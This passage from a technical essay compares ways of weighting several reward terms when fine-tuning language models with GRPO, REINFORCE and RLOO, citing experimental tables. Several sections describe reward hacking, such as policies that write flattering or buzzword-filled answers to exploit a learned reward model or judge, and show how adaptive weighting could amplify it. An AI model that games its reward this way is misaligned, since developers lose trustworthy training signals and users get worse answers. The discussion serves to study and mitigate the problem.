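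The factor scales the whole sum, so it leaves the ratio between the terms unchanged. When the factor is 0.57, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 become 0.28, 0.14 and 0.14, and accuracy still counts twice as much as each of the others. The method can make updates larger or smaller, much like a change in the learning rate, but it can't increase the weight of one objective relative to another.

Under GRPO, scaling the reward by a constant probably has no effect. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any constant scaling. Lu and colleagues don't discuss this, but their runs probably included the division. They trained with a software library called verl, whose documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* mentions switching off the division only for a variant called DrGRPO.

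The experiments used Qwen3-8B, trained on maths problems with three rewards, each worth 0 or 1. One reward checked the answer against the reference, one compared the response's length with the average length of earlier responses, and one looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning, such as the words "first" and "second". The runs used three sets of weights with three reinforcement learning methods: GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. The table shows accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on each run's Pareto front.

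| Method and weights | Fixed weights | With hypervolume factor |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy first | 83.2%, 701, 96.2% | 85.0%, 619, 97.0% |
| GRPO, equal | 83.2%, 687, 93.5% | 82.5%, 683, 95.5% |
| GRPO, efficiency first | 83.7%, 650, 97.0% | 84.0%, 731, 96.7% |
| REINFORCE, accuracy first | 78.9%, 837, 97.7% | 80.5%, 827, 98.8% |
| REINFORCE, equal | 79.8%, 872, 99.4% | 78.8%, 837, 97.8% |
| REINFORCE, efficiency first | 77.8%, 676, 98.5% | 79.0%, 618, 100% |
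| RLOO, accuracy first | 82.7%, 677, 96.5% | 82.9%, 813, 94.0% |
| RLOO, equal | 82.0%, 720, 94.0% | 82.3%, 639, 95.5% |
| RLOO, efficiency first | 83.0%, 565, 96.7% | 84.3%, 700, 98.0% |

The factor improved all three results in four of the nine comparisons. In the other five, fixed weights did better on at least one objective. If the factor did cancel under GRPO, chance produced the differences in the first three rows, which are as large as 1.8 points of accuracy, 82 tokens and 2 points of clarity. Only three of the 18 differences in the remaining rows exceed these amounts. The REINFORCE results also come from the fastest-converging of three runs, for both the method and its baselines.

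Other methods use the spread of the scores as a sign of how much the model still has to learn. He and colleagues weight each term by its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean). For a 0-or-1 reward, the coefficient is 1 when half the responses succeed and 0.33 when 90% do, so a term loses weight as the model improves on it. On a tool-calling task, this weighting raised overall accuracy over equal weights by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points in all four comparisons.

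The coefficient of variation is a poor fit for a learned reward because it depends on where the scale starts. If feedback scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2, the coefficient is 0.5. Adding 8 points to every score reduces it to 0.1, even though the shift makes no difference to a Bradley–Terry model. He and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and suggest rescaling the scores first. They tested rewards from a language-model judge for the quality and conciseness of summaries, and the combined score rose from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 under GRPO. But the same judge supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so the test couldn't have detected a policy that exploited the judge.

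*DVAO* multiplies each normalised term by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ within the group, as well as its nominal weight. The standard deviations then cancel, leaving

$$A = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\big(r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}.$$

The top line is the ordinary weighted sum minus its mean, so the balance between the terms is the same as under plain GRPO. Only the size of the update changes, falling by about a quarter in the earlier example where feedback dominated the advantage. This change can help. With rewards for correctness and length, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an average maths accuracy of 42.2%, against 39.0% with the plain sum. But the method does not restrain a feedback term that dominates because its scores vary a lot.

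### Gradients

The second rule from Lu and colleagues does shift weight between terms. Each term has a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that term fastest. The rule measures how much a small step in that direction would help all the terms together:

$$I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}.$$

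Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and a larger $\mu$ makes the weights change more slowly. $I_i$ is the squared length of term $i$'s gradient plus its agreement with the other gradients. A term therefore gains weight if the model can still improve on it quickly, or if improving it also helps the others.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 1) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (−1, 1) for conciseness. Their sum is (2, 3), so the three values of $I$ are 7, 5 and 1. If the weights start equal and $\eta/\mu$ is 0.1, one update changes them to 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. In the real runs, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing.

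Lu and colleagues compared this rule with fixed weights under new training settings, with a declining learning rate and clipping effectively switched off. The next table shows the results for the efficiency-first weights in this experiment and the earlier one.

| | Fixed, earlier settings | Fixed, new settings | Gradient rule, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.7%, 650, 97.0% | 83.5%, 842, 95.0% | 83.6%, 650, 98.0% |
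| REINFORCE | 77.8%, 676, 98.5% | 75.5%, 1,361, 82.5% | 80.2%, 1,202, 86.8% |
| RLOO | 83.0%, 565, 96.7% | 83.0%, 824, 94.0% | 82.0%, 701, 98.0% |

Under the new settings, the gradient rule did better than fixed weights on every measure except accuracy with RLOO. But the new settings seem to have hurt the fixed-weight runs. Under the earlier settings, fixed weights did about as well as the gradient rule with GRPO, and gave more accurate and shorter responses with RLOO. A developer can choose the settings as well as the weights, so the first column is also a relevant baseline.

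The gradient rule may still have an advantage. In further tests, Lu and colleagues used the same constant learning rate for both of their methods and the fixed weights, and the gradient rule achieved the best overall trade-off on SafeSQL, which tests whether database code is correct and secure. With two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy consistently fell as answers got shorter, and neither method helped much.

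The gradient rule reached its Pareto front in about 9% fewer steps than fixed weights, but each step takes more computation because it needs a separate gradient for every term. When He and colleagues re-ran the rule with two rewards, steps took 159% to 189% longer. Tool-calling accuracy rose from 32.6% to 33.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, and fell from 36.3% to 35.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

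An older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), looks for a direction that improves every term at once. It chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. For example, if two terms have gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 1), the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the combined gradient is (0.4, 0.8), and both terms improve at the same rate. If no direction improves every term, the model is at a Pareto stationary point and training stops.

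That guarantee doesn't rule out over-optimisation. A model that gets the highest possible feedback score and answers every question wrongly is at a Pareto stationary point, because no small change can raise its feedback score. MGDA also can't undo an exploit if doing so would lower predicted feedback, since it only takes steps that improve every term. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) also faults MGDA for letting the term with the smallest gradient largely determine the update direction, and for ignoring the developer's priorities.

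*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) reduces the computation with a method called PAMA, which balances the terms' advantages instead of their gradients and sets negative advantages to zero. The paper proves that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point if the gradients change smoothly, the learning rate is small enough and the rewards are bounded. It also reports that PAMA beat fixed weights when GPT-2 was trained to write long, positive film reviews. But in a re-implementation by Lu and colleagues, PAMA reached only 34% to 38% accuracy on maths, while fixed weights reached 76% to 84%.

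### When the improving term is the exploitable one

Lu and colleagues used rewards that a program could check, so they didn't test what happens when one term is a flawed prediction of approval. The clarity check is crude, since a model can write "first" and "second" without reasoning clearly, but they used the same kind of check to measure the results.

A rule that moves weight towards terms that are still improving can worsen over-optimisation of a learned feedback term. A correctness reward stops rising once the answers are right, but an exploitable feedback score can keep rising as long as the policy finds new errors in the feedback model. The rule will then move weight towards the feedback term when further gains in it are least likely to reflect real improvement.

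This could happen under the gradient rule. Suppose the goal term has a gradient of length 1, the feedback term has one of length 3, and the two gradients conflict, with a dot product of −1. Then $I$ is 1 − 1 = 0 for the goal and 9 − 1 = 8 for feedback. With $\eta/\mu$ at 0.1, one update raises the feedback weight from 0.5 to 0.69, even though improving the feedback score makes the answers worse. The conflict lowers both values of $I$ equally, so the term with the longer gradient still gains weight.

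The hypervolume factor has a similar weakness. Suppose the best checkpoint so far scores 0.8 on correctness and 0.5 on feedback, and the next scores 0.7 and 0.9 because its responses have become more flattering. The hypervolume, which is an area here, grows from 0.40 to 0.68, so the factor rises to 0.91, almost twice its minimum. Using validation prompts doesn't prevent this, because the same reward model scores the responses.

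Weighting terms by their coefficient of variation could reinforce an exploit while it is spreading. If a term were just a fixed bonus for one shortcut, its coefficient would be 2 when 20% of responses used the shortcut and 0.23 when 95% did. The term would therefore get the most weight while the shortcut was still rare, and lose that weight only once nearly every response used it.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it fails if the feedback term improves more slowly than the others or if its gains are genuine. The closest evidence is DeepSeek's experience with its helpfulness reward, which supports the premise that a learned score can keep improving after a useful measure has started to get worse. But DeepSeek-AI wasn't using a rule that would have raised the weight in response. In the planted-bias experiments with CHERRL, which are relevant to another step of the argument,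 a larger weight on a flawed term generally made hacking begin earlier.

### Giving uncertain scores less weight

Another approach is to trust the reward model less when its scores are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to single responses instead of a whole term. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. The reward model gives 8 points to a concise, useful answer and 20 to a long one full of buzzwords, and the group's average is 9. GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

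One method uses a reward model that predicts a range of plausible rewards as well as a single score, and gives responses with a wide range less influence on the update. It reportedly led to less reward hacking than standard GRPO in experiments on three preference datasets. A separate set of examples calibrates the ranges so that they contain the true reward with a chosen probability. This guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as those examples, but training shifts the policy's responses away from it. The ranges may therefore become unreliable when the developer most needs them.

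The ensemble rules for combining several reward models also reduce the reward for uncertain responses. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging, taking the lowest score and subtracting a multiple of the variance are all limits or approximations of one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average covers the plausible rewards for a response and $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. When $\beta$ is very large, the result is the ordinary average. When it is very small, it is the lowest score.

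In the earlier example, the five models in the ensemble scored a flattering answer 2.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.70, but the formula gives 0.44 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.12 at $\beta = 0.01$. The honest answer, with scores between 0.5 and 0.7, gets 0.60 at $\beta = 1$ and so ranks higher. When the models disagree, the formula lowers the score more if the KL penalty is weaker. This makes sense because a weak penalty lets the policy move further towards responses that the models may misjudge.

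Evidence from outside language models is encouraging but limited. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in GridWorld, a set of simple simulated grids. Uncertainty estimates can also be poor, and *RewardUQ* (2026) examines how a reward model's design and training affect their quality.

Uncertainty weighting would probably not have stopped the goodbyes in Meta's chatbot. There was plenty of data on messages with "bye", so the heart predictor's uncertainty about them was likely low.

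### Letting an outside evaluation move the weights

The safest signal for adjusting weights is a measure that training doesn't reward and that doesn't share the reward model's biases. In DeepSeek's case, a rule based on CodeForces performance could have cut the preference reward's weight when that performance began to fall. A rule based on the reward itself would have missed the problem, because the reward kept improving. Moskovitz and colleagues used an evaluation score to move thresholds during training in their search for proxy points, and a developer could move weights in the same way. The learned multipliers in constrained training instead respond to whether a term's own score has reached its threshold.

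Like a stopping rule, this kind of rule has to allow for noise. Suppose it halves the feedback weight whenever the outside measure is lower than at the previous check. If quality isn't changing, noise alone will lower the measure at about half of the checks, so six comparisons will typically cut the weight to an eighth of its original value.

Halving the weight may also have little effect under GRPO if the feedback term is often the only one that varies within a group. The developer would then have to set the weight to zero, remove the prompts where this happens or stop dividing by the spread of the group's rewards.

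Once the developer uses an outside measure to adjust the weights, that measure has some influence on what the policy learns, though much less than a term in the reward does. The developer therefore needs a different measure to judge the finished model.

An option that takes less work is to use the evaluation once, to set a schedule. The developer could start from a late checkpoint of a pilot run, turn on the feedback term and count the steps until the outside measure peaks. If the peak came after 600 steps, the final run might use feedback for only its last 400. Starting from a late checkpoint matters because a policy that has already mastered the goal term may learn an exploit sooner than an untrained one.
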